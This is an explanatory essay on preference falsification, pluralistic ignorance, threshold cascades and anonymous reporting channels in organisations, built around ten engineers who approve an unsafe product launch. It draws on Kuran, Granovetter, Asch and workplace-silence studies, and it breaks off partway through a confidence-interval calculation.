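# Preference falsification and how anonymous channels reveal hidden views inside organisations

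## What it means to hide a view, and what an anonymous channel is

Preference falsification means stating a preference that differs from the one a person privately holds, because of perceived pressure from other people. The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term in *Chameleon voters and public choice* (1987), an article about open voting, and has since used it to explain the politeness of dinner guests, university hiring and the sudden collapse of dictatorships. Anonymous channels, such as the secret ballot and the whistleblowing hotline, let people say things they would not say under their own names.

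Suppose ten engineers meet to decide whether to launch a product. The manager goes round the table, all ten say yes, and the manager records a unanimous approval. But six of them think the product is unsafe and would rather wait. They say yes because people above them care about the launch date and none of the six wants to be the one who delays it.

An engineer's public preference is what she says she wants when others can see who said it. Her private preference is what she would say if saying it couldn't hurt her socially or professionally. Four of the ten engineers want to launch and say so. The other six say "launch" but want to wait, so they have falsified their preferences. The manager recorded ten for launching and none for waiting, but if the engineers had answered freely, six would have chosen to wait and four to launch.

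Kuran's wording changed slightly over the years. In his 1987 article, private preferences are the ones people would express in a secret ballot. *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) keeps that test and puts private and public preferences on a scale from 0 to 1, so the gap between them has a size. An engineer who wants the product cancelled hides more by saying yes than one who wants another week of tests. In his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), as quoted by the economics website Econlib, a private preference became what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures". An organisation can hold a secret ballot but can't remove every social pressure, and some people may go on guarding their answers even when nobody could trace them. Later accounts, such as The Hindu's, sometimes date the term to the book, but it is eight years older.

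The pressure only has to be perceived. It counts even if nobody would have punished the speaker, and even if her manager was hoping for an objection. So a manager who has never penalised anyone for bad news cannot conclude that her staff bring it to her.

Someone who says "launch" while wanting to wait is misstating a preference. If they say "the tests look fine" while believing that the tests show a fault, they are engaging in what Kuran calls knowledge falsification, which is misstating what one knows or believes to be true because of perceived pressure. The two usually go together, because an approval without reasons is unconvincing. In an interview for Hidden Brain's *A Conspiracy of Silence* (2020), Kuran described preference falsification as a form of lying that disguises both the preference and the information underneath it. But either can occur without the other. One engineer may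 report two failed tests accurately and then vote yes against her own wish. Another may want to launch because she judges the risk worth taking, yet tell the meeting that there is no risk because her colleagues treat any mention of it as disloyal.

Some writers use "preference falsification" for hiding either a preference or a belief. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Preference Falsification* (2025), describes it as people not always saying what they prefer or believe. The distinction matters in an organisation with a safety problem, because an engineer who hides her preference puts the manager's count of opinions off by one, but if she hides what she knows about a failed test, the manager may never learn the only fact that should have settled the matter.

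### What resembles falsification

Tact can be a form of preference falsification. The publisher's description of Kuran's book gives the example of a dinner guest who tells her host she is enjoying food she finds bland. Whether such a remark does harm depends on whether somebody bases a decision on it. Kuran told Hidden Brain about guests who all agree to watch a film that few of them want to see. They thank the host, who concludes that the group loves films, and the same thing may happen at the next gathering. Other kinds of tact don't falsify a preference. A doctor who keeps a grim prognosis from a dying patient is hiding information rather than her own preference, and an engineer who says "I would be more comfortable with another week of testing" is still stating her view, though gently.

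Silence is harder to classify. An engineer may say nothing because she has not read the test report and has no opinion, or she may be keeping an objection to herself, which is self-censorship. Kuran said in the same interview that falsification is the broader idea, because it can include speaking up for the side one disagrees with. He gave an example from his economics department at the University of Southern California, which was under pressure to hire more women. Most members were willing, but there was a worry that deciding in advance to hire a woman might sacrifice quality. Kuran recalled that members quite commonly voiced this worry in private, but nobody raised it in the department meeting. Members who shared the worry and stayed quiet were censoring themselves, while any who went on to praise the plan against their own judgement would have been falsifying their views. The distinction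 mostly disappears when the chair asks for objections and everyone knows that silence will be counted as consent.

Organisational silence means that staff widely withhold concerns or opinions about problems at work. It is a pattern across a workforce, whereas falsification is something one person does on one occasion. A whole company can be silent in this sense without anybody having said anything false.

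People also sincerely change their minds. Suppose the most senior engineers speak first and approve. The newest engineer arrived with doubts, but she concludes that they must know something she does not, and now she wants to launch. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, use the term informational cascade for the spread of a belief among people who have incomplete information and rely on what others appear to believe. In a reputational cascade, people endorse the apparent majority view to earn approval or avoid disapproval, whatever they actually think. Dissent can vanish from discussion either way, so an observer in the meeting could not tell which had happened. The two processes also reinforce each other. If some of the senior engineers were falsifying their views, the newcomer has sincerely adopted a view that they never held. An anonymous survey the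 next day would correctly count her as a supporter, but the manager would still not learn how little evidence she had for her view.

Strategic voting can also look like falsification. If the engineers can vote to launch now, wait a month, or cancel, one who wants to cancel but sees no chance of it may vote to wait. She would vote the same way in a secret ballot, where no colleague could reward or punish her, so social pressure doesn't explain her choice. A secret ballot removes the fear of being seen, but it doesn't always reveal private preferences because people can still vote tactically.

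### Pluralistic ignorance

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not. It often accompanies preference falsification, and people easily confuse the two. But falsification concerns what a person says rather than what she believes about everyone else, so the ten engineers can have either one without the other.

Suppose the six doubters have lunch together the day before the meeting and share their doubts. Each now knows that a majority wants to wait. But a director attends the meeting, and all six say yes because they fear for their promotions. They have all falsified their preferences, even though each knew what the others thought.

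In another version of the example, there is no lunch or meeting, and the manager asks each engineer for her view by private email. All ten answer honestly, and six write that the product is unsafe. Nobody sees anyone else's reply, and the cheerful preparations lead each of the six to assume that few others agree with her. Nobody has falsified her view, yet the group is in pluralistic ignorance, and only the manager knows how many engineers think the product is unsafe.

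After the lunch, the six lack protection, and publishing a count would tell them nothing new. After the emails, a count would give them the information they lack. To find out which situation a group is in, one has to ask people what they think and, separately, what they believe their colleagues think.

In the original meeting, both problems are probably present, because each doubter hears nine colleagues say yes and may believe them. Duffy and Lafky (2018), in *Living a Lie*, modelled how such a group behaves as private opinion changes. Players in their game weigh expressing a preference honestly against a desire to conform. An experiment supported their main predictions, which concern the point when most people have come to hold a once unpopular view but do not know that the others hold it too. A team could reach that point after a run of bad test results, with each engineer noticing only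 her own change of mind.

### Who can identify the speaker

Organisations often use the word "anonymous" for arrangements that protect people very differently. An answer is anonymous if nobody, including the recipient, can link it to the person who gave it. It is confidential if the recipient can identify the person but promises not to tell. It is de-identified if it started out with a name attached and somebody then removed the name.

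| Arrangement | Example with the ten engineers | Who could identify the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Each drops an identical printed slip into a box | Nobody, so long as the slips carry no other clue |
| Confidential | A consultant interviews each of them and reports only totals | The consultant, and anyone who gets hold of the consultant's notes |
| De-identified | The personnel office deletes the names from a file of survey answers | Anyone with the original file, and anyone who can match the details that remain |

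Those remaining details can be enough to identify someone. If the file still lists sex and years of service, and only one of the ten is a woman in her first year, her manager can identify her without her name.

Confidentiality lets the recipient go back to the speaker with questions and check that a report comes from someone who works there. But the speaker depends on the recipient's promise, and a court order, a data breach or a change of management can reveal who spoke even if the recipient made that promise in good faith. A survey with a personal link for each employee is normally confidential at best, even if the sender calls it anonymous.

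Anonymity can also fail, sometimes because the vote count reveals how people voted. If all ten slips in the box agree, anyone who sees the count knows how every engineer voted. If the count is nine to one, the lone dissenter knows how all her colleagues voted. An otherwise untraceable note can identify its writer through a turn of phrase or a fact that only one person knew.

Staff and organisations use several channels of this kind:

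- In a staff survey, the organisation puts the same questions to everyone and counts the answers.
- With an altered-answer question, which survey researchers call randomised response, chance changes some of the answers, so that no single answer reveals the respondent's view.
- On a reporting line, a member of staff describes a particular problem to someone with the job of looking into it, and may or may not give a name.
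- An information escrow is a third party that holds a report and releases it only under a set condition, such as the arrival of a second matching report.
- In an open letter with unnamed signatures, staff publish a shared statement while some or all of those who signed it withhold their names.

Surveys suit hidden preferences, because the manager wants to know how many people hold a view. When people are hiding knowledge, a report from one well-informed person may be enough, so reporting lines and escrows are more suitable.

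### What hidden views do to decisions

Managers base decisions on what people tell them. In Kuran's 1987 model, a policy with few private supporters can receive strong public support under open voting. Secret voting removes that possibility, but Kuran also explored why a group might not adopt it. In the engineers' meeting, one obstacle is that anyone who asks for a secret vote hints at how she would vote.

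Besides distorting the count, the six engineers' silence meant that the four who sincerely approved did so without hearing their colleagues' reasons, which might have changed some of their minds. Engineers who join next year will read in the minutes that nobody objected to the design. According to the description of Kuran's book, if falsification props up an arrangement for long enough, people may come to accept it more and more genuinely. By then an anonymous channel would reveal little dissent. The six may have misread the tests, but their colleagues can't check concerns they haven't heard.

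Leaders with excellent information can be as badly misled as anyone. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran points to Iran, where the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure only sixteen months before the monarchy fell. As late as June 1978, the Shah thought the demonstrators were a fanatic fringe. That spring Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, was telling close associates that the Shah would survive. Kuran chose revolutions that had come as surprises, so his cases cannot show how often leaders misread their people. An employer's penalties are also far milder than a secret police's. But the engineers' manager shares one problem with these leaders, because the people she would ask for the truth have a reason to distort it.

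Waiting until afterwards to ask people what they believed does not help. Kuran told Hidden Brain that after the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, a New York Times reporter went to Prague to look for Communists and could not find one. People who had built careers in the party said they had only been playing along. Some surely had been, and Kuran concedes that it is hard after such a change to tell the sincere believers from the falsifiers. If the engineers' product fails, the four who honestly backed it will have a reason to recall doubts they never had. The manager would therefore have to ask all ten before anyone knows how the launch turned out.

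## Why people conform in public, and why the silence lasts

Six of the ten engineers wanted to wait, but all six said yes to the launch. In Kuran's model in *Sparks and prairie fires*, each of them may have been acting sensibly, given what she expected the others to say. An engineer deciding how to answer might care about what happens to the product, how colleagues and managers will treat her afterwards, and whether she can say what she believes. Kuran leaves out what happens to the product, because one person's answer hardly changes it.

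Suppose an engineer values a delay at 100 points on her own scale, and her objection would raise the chance of a delay by one percentage point. Her expected gain from objecting is one point. If objecting would also lose her some of her manager's goodwill, which she values at ten points, she will keep quiet, even though she values the delay ten times as much as that goodwill. She would benefit from a delay no matter who brought it about, but the loss of goodwill from her objection would fall only on her.

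Kuran was modelling whole countries, and he assumes that even the most influential person's stated view carries very little weight. He does let the weights differ, so that a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. The assumption is hard to dispute for a country but less convincing for a meeting of ten, where an engineer who holds the only copy of a failed test might stop a launch by herself. His argument therefore best fits companies with thousands of employees. If someone whose information would settle the matter stays silent, either the penalty for speaking must be large or she must doubt that anyone would act on what she said.

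### How a threshold arises

That leaves reputation and integrity. Put each engineer's private preference, x, on Kuran's scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means launching now and 1 means cancelling the product. In public there are only two camps, those who support the launch and those who object. If an engineer expects a share S of the team to object, her two options are worth:

- supporting the launch: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)
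- objecting: F(S) + N(x)

Here f and F are the reputational rewards of belonging to each camp. Each grows with the size of its camp, because members give one another company, support and a sense of importance. N is the satisfaction of honesty, which grows as what she says comes closer to what she thinks.

Kuran leaves the exact functions open, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Let each camp's reward be ten points multiplied by its share of the team, and let complete honesty also be worth ten points. An engineer with a private preference of 0.8, who would like a very long delay, then faces this choice:

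| Share she expects to object | Value of supporting the launch | Value of objecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 + 2 = 12 | 0 + 8 = 8 |
| 10% | 9 + 2 = 11 | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| 20% | 8 + 2 = 10 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| 30% | 7 + 2 = 9 | 3 + 8 = 11 |

She breaks even at 20 per cent. If we assume that people speak honestly when the two sides balance, this is her threshold, the share who must already be speaking before she will. With these numbers, anyone's threshold is 1 − x. An engineer who wants to cancel the product will object alone, and one at the midpoint will wait for half the team. If complete honesty were worth six points instead of ten, even the engineer who wants to cancel would wait until a fifth of the team had objected.

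If the engineers placed no value on honesty, they would all have the same threshold of one half and would change sides together. Kuran objects that the economist Gordon Tullock's theory of revolution, which leaves out the value of honesty, doesn't fit what happened in Iran. Many of the Shah's supporters went over to Khomeini as the Shah weakened, but at different times, and some held out at great risk even after he had fallen. In Kuran's model, the people who privately preferred the Shah most strongly stay longest because they would lose the most integrity by changing sides.

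Kuran also assumes that nobody gains by stating a position between the two camps. He defends this by noting that political parties treat members who think for themselves harshly, though he admits the assumption is an extreme simplification. An office is often more forgiving, and an engineer may be able to ask for another week of tests without either side treating her as an enemy. The assumption suits the launch meeting only because the manager asked each person for a yes or a no.

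### Ten thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter made thresholds a standard tool for studying crowds. Granovetter (1978) used riots as his example. As more people join a riot, the police become less likely to catch any one of them, so joining becomes less risky. People differ in how much safety they need before they join. The same reasoning applies to objecting in a meeting, where the risk is the manager's displeasure rather than arrest.

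Suppose that the ten engineers have the following thresholds, in per cent of the team:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The engineer with a threshold of 0 speaks against the launch. Only 10 per cent of the team is now objecting, and nobody else will object until at least 20 per cent are, so the others support the launch and the manager records one dissenter.

If the second engineer's threshold falls from 20 to 10, she joins the first objector. Perhaps she has read one more test log, or has a job offer elsewhere and worries less about promotion. The share objecting is now 20 per cent, which is enough for the third engineer to join. The third brings it to 30, which is enough for the fourth, and so on up to the ninth, whose threshold is 80. The tenth stays silent because he would need everybody to be objecting. Nine people now object instead of one, although only one person's threshold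 has changed and the average has moved only from 47 to 46.

On the scale used above, people with thresholds over 50 per cent privately lean towards launching. The six doubters are therefore the first six on the list, though the sixth only just counts as one. The manager heard one objection when six people had doubts. After the change she hears nine, three of them from engineers who would rather launch. So people can also hide their private views during an outbreak of dissent. This is how Kuran explains why revolutionary governments so often turn on their own supporters. The leaders have seen how quickly people deserted the old regime, and have reason to suspect that many in the cheering crowd preferred that regime.

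Macy and Evtushenko (2020) restate the general rule in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. For a cascade to reach everybody, at every stage where n people are already speaking, more than n people must have thresholds of n or lower. In the original list, one engineer is speaking and only one has a threshold of 1 or lower, so the cascade stops. In Granovetter's own illustration, 100 people have thresholds running from 0 to 99, and all of them join. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, only the instigator acts.

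By the same arithmetic, a very unhappy group can stay silent while a fairly contented one protests. Macy and Evtushenko imagine a group in which everyone will join once one other person has. Nobody acts because nobody will go first, although these people are far more willing to act than Granovetter's hundred, whose average threshold is 49.5. A manager therefore can't tell how unhappy her staff are from how many complain. She also can't predict when they will start complaining, because she would need to know each person's threshold to within a few points, and most people probably couldn't state their own.

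These results come from arithmetic and computer simulation, and Granovetter's original article contained no empirical test. One of the most striking results, the unpredictability of the outcome, also depends on the unrealistic assumption that people act exactly when the number of others acting reaches their threshold. When Macy and Evtushenko let simulated people stray slightly from their thresholds, most of the unpredictability disappeared. Occasionally someone speaks a little early, which is enough to fill a gap between thresholds and can also start a cascade in a group where nobody would otherwise speak first. The effect grows with the size of the group, so a stalled silence is more plausible among ten engineers than in a company of ten thousand.

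In a large company, people do not see everyone. An engineer who would object once two colleagues had done so may stay silent because the two who objected work in another building. Granovetter recognised that these gaps in visibility can stop a cascade as effectively as a missing threshold. Popular writers have sometimes been less careful with these models. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, traces the talk of "Twitter revolutions" during the Arab Spring back to Granovetter and Kuran, and complains that it left out important parts of their work.

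### What breaks a silence

In Kuran's formal model, people decide whether to object based on the share of people they expect to object, then revise that expectation when they see how many do. Silence lasts if, when everyone expects others to stay silent, everyone has reason to do the same.

Kuran describes two imaginary societies that look the same to an observer, because nobody in either openly opposes the government. In the first, a disturbance dies away if it leaves people expecting less than half the population to oppose the government. If they expect more than half, opposition grows to 80 per cent and stays there. In the second, the tipping point is only 20 per cent, and beyond it opposition becomes unanimous. Kuran measures each society's readiness for revolution by subtracting the push needed to start the shift from the size of the shift that would follow. This gives 0.3 (0.8 − 0.5)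 for the first society and 0.8 (1 − 0.2) for the second.

In Kuran's model, growing discontent can bring a society where people hide their views closer to open opposition, but cannot cause that shift alone. In one of his cases, a fifth of the population wants the most extreme change available, yet all of them still support the government in public because the penalties for going first outweigh the relief of being honest. He cites Snyder and Tilly's finding that collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960 did not rise and fall with mass discontent. Something else has to change as well. People may come to expect more others to speak out, or the penalties for speaking may fall.

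Penalties for dissent often fall because the people in charge mean well. Before the Iranian revolution, the Shah had given the press more freedom and opened some military trials of civilians to the public, apparently to forestall pressure from US President Jimmy Carter. Kuran thinks these measures, though popular, helped the opposition grow because open criticism showed others how many people shared their views. He draws on the historian Alexis de Tocqueville, who made a similar observation about France before 1789. So if a manager begins to welcome objections and promptly receives many, her staff may have been unhappy for years rather than made unhappy by her openness.

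Accidents can also bring hidden opposition into the open. In a speech in Switzerland early in 1917, Lenin predicted that people his age would not live to see the revolution in Russia. A few weeks later, rumours of a food shortage led people to queue in the streets of Petrograd. That same day, a large industrial complex had locked out 20,000 workers, off-duty soldiers were looking for distraction, and women workers were marching for Women's Day. The crowds merged, the regiments sent to control them fell apart, and the monarchy collapsed within four days. On another day, the same queues might have led only to grumbling.

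Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the argument to the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989. He argues that East Europeans hid how much they despised these governments, and so misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. This made the governments look invincible, which gave people a reason to keep hiding their views.

### Does the theory explain too much?

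A sceptic could object that Kuran's theory can explain any outcome, because nobody observed people's thresholds for speaking out beforehand. If people start speaking out, he can say that they had been hiding their views. If they stay silent, he can say that their thresholds were too far apart, or that they were content after all.

Kuran predicts that as long as people hide their preferences and watch one another before speaking, some upheavals will surprise everyone, however good the analysts are. In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, Kuran (1995) added that a theory that accurately forecasts revolutions, including their timing, would prove him wrong.

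This makes the theory testable, but Kuran's test is weak. Analysts would also keep missing revolutions if revolutions depended on accidents, or if intelligence agencies were bad at their jobs, and neither explanation requires anyone to falsify their preferences. Better evidence would be a record of people's private views from before the event, compared with what they were saying in public at the time. In 1989 Kuran hoped for something similar. He mentioned work at the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, on measuring the gap between private and public preferences, and thought it might soon be possible to track how ripe a society was for revolution. He also recognised that announcing the result could set off the revolution or prompt the government to prevent it. An employer that surveys its staff in advance has a much easier task than someone polling a dictatorship, though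 publishing the results might change what staff say next.

Kuran's explanation of why people later think they saw a revolution coming is better supported. Events that fit the outcome become easier to remember, and people look for causes as large as the effect, so a run of small accidents seems inadequate to explain a revolution. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found in experiments that people who know how something turned out overestimate what they and others could have known beforehand. Training reduced this error but did not eliminate it. An investigator reconstructing a failed launch would therefore do well to rely on documents written before the launch, as Tocqueville relied almost entirely on documents written before the French Revolution.

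A different objection is that preference falsification may not be widespread enough to show that ordinary people lack the courage democracy needs. The reviewer who raised this doubt, in the book review *The ever-shifting psychological foundations of democratic theory*, accepted that falsification matters for polls and elections.

### What people do in the laboratory

Historical cases can't easily show that having an audience made a particular person say something she believed was false. Experimenters can come closer by asking a question with an obvious right answer.

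In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), the psychologist Solomon Asch described experiments in which a participant joined a group to say which of three lines matched a given line in length. The others were Asch's accomplices. On 12 of 18 rounds, they all gave the same plainly wrong answer aloud, and the participant then had to answer in front of them. About a third of the participants' answers on those 12 rounds were wrong, and roughly three quarters of participants gave at least one wrong answer.

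Asch describes the majority as "a group of equals", so nobody in the room had power over the participant's career. He also ran a version in which the participant heard the others speak but wrote his own answers down, and far fewer of the written answers were wrong. This difference is good evidence that people misreport what they see to avoid standing out. Some written answers were still wrong, possibly because hearing several others agree can make a person doubt his own eyes. Asch interviewed the participants straight after the session, before telling them its purpose, and the interviews revealed both self-doubt and a wish to fit in (Asch 1952, *Group Pressure and the Modification of Judgments*).

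Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard set out to separate these two influences in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). They called the pressure to meet other people's expectations normative, and the use of other people's answers as evidence informational. They repeated Asch's task with 101 students at New York University. Some students sat with three accomplices and answered aloud. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons, and saw lights that supposedly showed three other students' choices. Everyone behind a partition was "Subject No. 3", and a hidden assistant controlled the lights. Each student went through the 18 rounds twice, once with the lines in view and once from memory, and faced a wrong majority in 24 of the 36 rounds.

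Some students also wrote down their own answer before learning anyone else's. The table gives the average number of times students gave the same wrong answer as the majority.

| Situation | No written answer first | Unsigned written answer first | Signed written answer, handed in later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 | 1.67 | 2.52 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Anonymous, competing as a team | 12.47 | not tried | not tried |

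Anonymity reduced the errors by about a sixth among students who wrote nothing down beforehand. Deutsch and Gerard reported the difference as statistically reliable, but each of these two groups had only 13 students. The partitions also hid the others' raised eyebrows, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of being identifiable. But questionnaires afterwards showed that many students had not realised that nobody could tell which answers were theirs, and Deutsch and Gerard thought clearer instructions would have made the effect larger. A staff survey can fail in the same way if employees do not understand or believe that their answers are anonymous.

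Writing an answer down first made far more difference than anonymity did, cutting errors by about three quarters even when the students kept the sheet and then threw it away. Deutsch and Gerard attributed this to a pressure to be true to one's own judgement. Errors fell by less when other students wrote on a pad and erased each answer right after the round. The engineers' manager could easily use the method by asking all ten to write down a view before anyone speaks. This would help an engineer who might otherwise talk herself out of her doubts on hearing the senior staff approve, though it would do less for someone who already knows what she thinks and has decided not to say it.

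The result for teams gives the most reason to doubt that anonymity is enough. Deutsch and Gerard told these students that they belonged to one of twenty groups, and that each member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of theatre tickets. Copying the majority's mistakes could only hurt their group's chances, yet these students made more than twice as many errors as the others behind partitions. Seven of the fifteen mentioned, without prompting, that they had felt an obligation to the rest of the group. Loyalty seems to have been enough to sway them even though nobody could punish them, and employees don't stop feeling loyal to colleagues when they fill in an anonymous form.

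All these experiments concern facts about lines, so they bear more directly on what Kuran calls knowledge falsification than on hidden preferences. They show that some people will misstate something obvious under mild pressure from strangers, even when little is at stake, and that privacy reduces this but doesn't eliminate it. Research in real workplaces is needed to find out how much employees who depend on their salaries will hide from a director.

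### People who punish the dissent they share

So far the pressure on each engineer has come from people who sincerely want the launch, or from her own fear of them. But some of the people who frown at an objector may privately agree with her.

Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, argue that people criticise those who object to a view they themselves privately doubt in order to prove that their own support is sincere. They call this false enforcement. An engineer who says yes against her own judgement worries that the others can tell, though probably more than she needs to, since psychologists have found that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. Anyone can say yes, so if a colleague objects, she can try to show that she means it by criticising him, as a true believer would.

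Three laboratory studies tested this. In the first, each participant at a wine tasting heard the others agree on an evaluation that the participant had good reason to doubt. Participants decided whether to go along with it, then judged how well the others had done, including one who had refused to agree. The second study followed a similar plan with an academic text instead of wine. In both, participants who had gone along because of social pressure later criticised the lone dissenter in public. The third study found that people who saw someone enforce a norm took that person to be a genuine supporter of it.

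If this happens in the launch meeting, the six doubters are in a worse position than the thresholds alone would suggest. One of them objects, and another, to protect herself, calls him alarmist. To the other four, she sounds like one more convinced supporter of the launch, so they lower their estimate of the opposition. Willer and colleagues contrast this with pluralistic ignorance, which they compare to a house of cards that accurate information could knock over. Enforcement makes the silence harder to break, because even a doubter who suspects that others agree with her faces real criticism if she speaks.

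How far the process can spread is less certain. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, simulated a population in which a few fanatics supported a norm and the vast majority opposed it. When everyone could see everyone else, the norm never took hold. When people saw only their immediate neighbours, it could take hold in one corner and spread. Adding ties between distant parts of the network made this less likely, and, surprisingly, so did adding fanatics. The simulated people followed simple rules that the programmers had chosen, but if the simulation is any guide, a company of closed-off teams is more exposed to such a norm than a single meeting of ten people who can all hear one another, and regular contact between teams offers some protection.

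Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, cite accounts of people quickly suspecting that a zealous enforcer has something to hide, and report experiments on when that suspicion arises. An engineer who attacks an objector too eagerly may convince her colleagues that she has doubts of her own. Laboratory experiments give fairly direct evidence that people sometimes punish a dissenter they privately agree with, but the idea that such people keep whole organisations silent remains a conjecture.

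### When the doubts themselves disappear

Suppose the engineers' product launches, nothing goes wrong for three years, and four of the six doubters leave. Their replacements find no objection in the minutes and sincerely support the design. The two remaining doubters have repeated the official reasons many times and have not heard the opposing ones since, so they may no longer remember exactly what had worried them.

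Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a summary of Kuran's ideas for students, describes how an idea goes from "unthinkable" to "unthought". At first, people avoid voicing the idea because others would think badly of them. As fewer people hear it, they become less aware of the approved view's drawbacks and more aware of its advantages, until nobody has a dissenting view to hide.

The drift should be slower where people learn from their own experience. A technician who runs the test rig every week will see the fault whether or not anyone mentions it, while someone in finance knows only what the engineers choose to report. A few persistent critics can also slow the drift, even if they persuade nobody, because their colleagues keep hearing the argument.

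The evidence for this part of the theory is much weaker than for the rest. Kuran's 1989 model takes private preferences as given, so it does not imply that they drift, and that claim needs a separate argument. Participants in the experiments by Asch and by Deutsch and Gerard sat through single sessions, far too short for anyone to forget an argument because they no longer heard it. Historical records cover longer periods, but a historian who finds no recorded objections to an old institution can't easily tell whether people had stopped objecting or had only stopped writing their objections down.

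The drift also means that strain may not be building during a long silence. After ten quiet years, staff might be nearly ready to revolt, or they might have come to believe what they had been pretending to believe. Kuran allows for both, and they look the same from the outside. An anonymous survey could tell them apart, since people still hiding doubts might disclose them, but it could not recover an objection that nobody on the staff remembers. To find that, the manager would have to check the original test reports or call the four engineers who left.

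## Checking whether apparent agreement is real

When a manager asks for objections and hears none, her staff may agree with the plan, not care about it, think objecting would change nothing, or be afraid to object. People in the same room can be silent for different reasons, and the remedies differ too. Anonymity may help frightened staff, but it does little for people who think nobody will act on what they say.

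| Why nobody objects | What else one would expect to see | A question to ask each person alone |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | They give reasons of their own and make plans that depend on the decision | "If the decision were yours alone, what would you do, and why?" |
| They don't care | They haven't read the papers and can't say what the alternative was | "What would change for you if we did the opposite?" |
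| They think speaking is useless | They used to raise such points and have stopped | "When did somebody last object to something like this, and what happened to the plan?" |
| They are afraid | Objections reach the manager second-hand, and staff talk more freely when a particular person is away | "If you had objected, what would have happened to you?" |

Futility and fear are easy to confuse, because both lead people to complain to one another and say nothing to the manager. One way to tell them apart is to ask people what would have happened if they had spoken up. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, asked this of employees who had kept a concern to themselves. An engineer who answers that the launch would have gone ahead anyway is describing futility, while one who answers that she would have been left off the next project is describing fear.

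Indifference belongs in the table because it looks the same as the other entries to whoever is leading the meeting, though researchers do not count it as silence. Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, a summary of a 2014 review by the management scholar Elizabeth Morrison, points out that someone with nothing to say is not withholding anything.

Agreement is the hardest of the four to confirm, because a frightened employee will also claim to agree. It helps if the person asking has no say over anyone's pay or promotion. Asking everyone for the plan's weakest point may also help, because doubters can then raise their concerns without appearing to oppose the launch.

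### What employees say about their own silence

Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees from part-time business classes at a large urban university, who worked in consulting, finance, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with someone above them. Only about half said they were generally comfortable raising problems at work.

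Most of what the interviewees withheld was ordinary. Fifteen of the 40 mentioned doubts about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, 14 mentioned problems with how the organisation worked or ideas for improving it, and eight mentioned ethics or fairness. Many gave more than one reason for staying silent: 12 feared a label such as "troublemaker", 11 feared damaging a relationship, 10 thought speaking would make no difference, 9 feared punishment such as losing a job or a promotion, and 8 did not want to hurt or embarrass someone. The order means little in such a small sample, since only three more people feared a label than feared punishment. But a manager who asked only about retaliation would miss many of these reasons. One woman at a consulting firm said she worried less about promotion than about becoming an outcast.

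Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 indicated that colleagues knew about the problem and were also uneasy about raising it. These 26 resemble the six engineers after their lunch, who knew that others shared their doubts and still said yes. However, the researchers heard about these colleagues only from the interviewees.

The interviewees were fairly young and had volunteered for a study they knew was about speaking up, so 34 in 40 is a poor estimate for employees in general. "At least once" also covers everything from a single brief episode to years of silence. The interviewees were relying on memory, and Milliken and colleagues suspected that business students like to think of themselves as outspoken, which would lead them to underreport their silence.

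People may also follow rules about speaking up that they have never examined. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used interviews in a large corporation and then surveys to study such rules, which people take for granted and therefore seldom test. A reader's summary, From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five:

- The boss identifies with the way things are done now, and will take criticism of it personally.
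- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up harms a career.

The rule that people need solid data before speaking up matters most where safety is at stake, because an engineer who notices an early sign of a fault will wait until she can prove it. Staff who hold such rules may not feel afraid. According to Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, Detert and Edmondson found that people sometimes hold back because speaking up feels out of place. Such people could truthfully answer no to a survey that asked "Are you afraid to speak up?". A better question would be whether a colleague with a worry but no proof ought to mention it in the meeting.

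Detert and Edmondson found that the five beliefs helped explain who stays silent, even after accounting for other factors. Some employees may still be right about how their boss treats critics. A manager who thinks her staff are mistaken can check what happened to the last few people who objected and, if the record is good, tell everyone.

Some experimental evidence supports futility as a reason for silence. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, in which Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key part in silence. The experiment matters because the surveys alone could not rule out that keeping quiet makes people feel powerless.

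Morrison later reviewed the field again, covering 158 papers published in leading journals between 2014 and 2021. According to Psych Safety's summary, she defines "voice" as informal, voluntary communication to people higher up that aims at improvement, which excludes complaints among colleagues and whistleblowing to outsiders. Her review is therefore a better guide to why an engineer doesn't mention a design flaw to her manager than to why she does or doesn't report it to a regulator. Morrison concluded that many important questions about voice and silence remained open.

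### Asking the same question with and without names

Interviews depend on people admitting why they kept quiet, but a company with a few hundred staff can test for fear of speaking up without asking anyone about it. Suppose it randomly picks 100 of its 200 engineers to receive a form that carries their name and goes to their manager. The other 100 receive an unmarked form to drop in a box. Both forms ask, "Should we launch on the planned date?" Twenty engineers object on the named form and 38 on the anonymous one.

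The gap is 18 percentage points. Some of it could be luck, since the random draw may have put more doubters in one group than in the other. The usual 95% interval allows for this:

0.18 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80/100 + 0.38 × 0.62/100) = 0.18 ± 0.12

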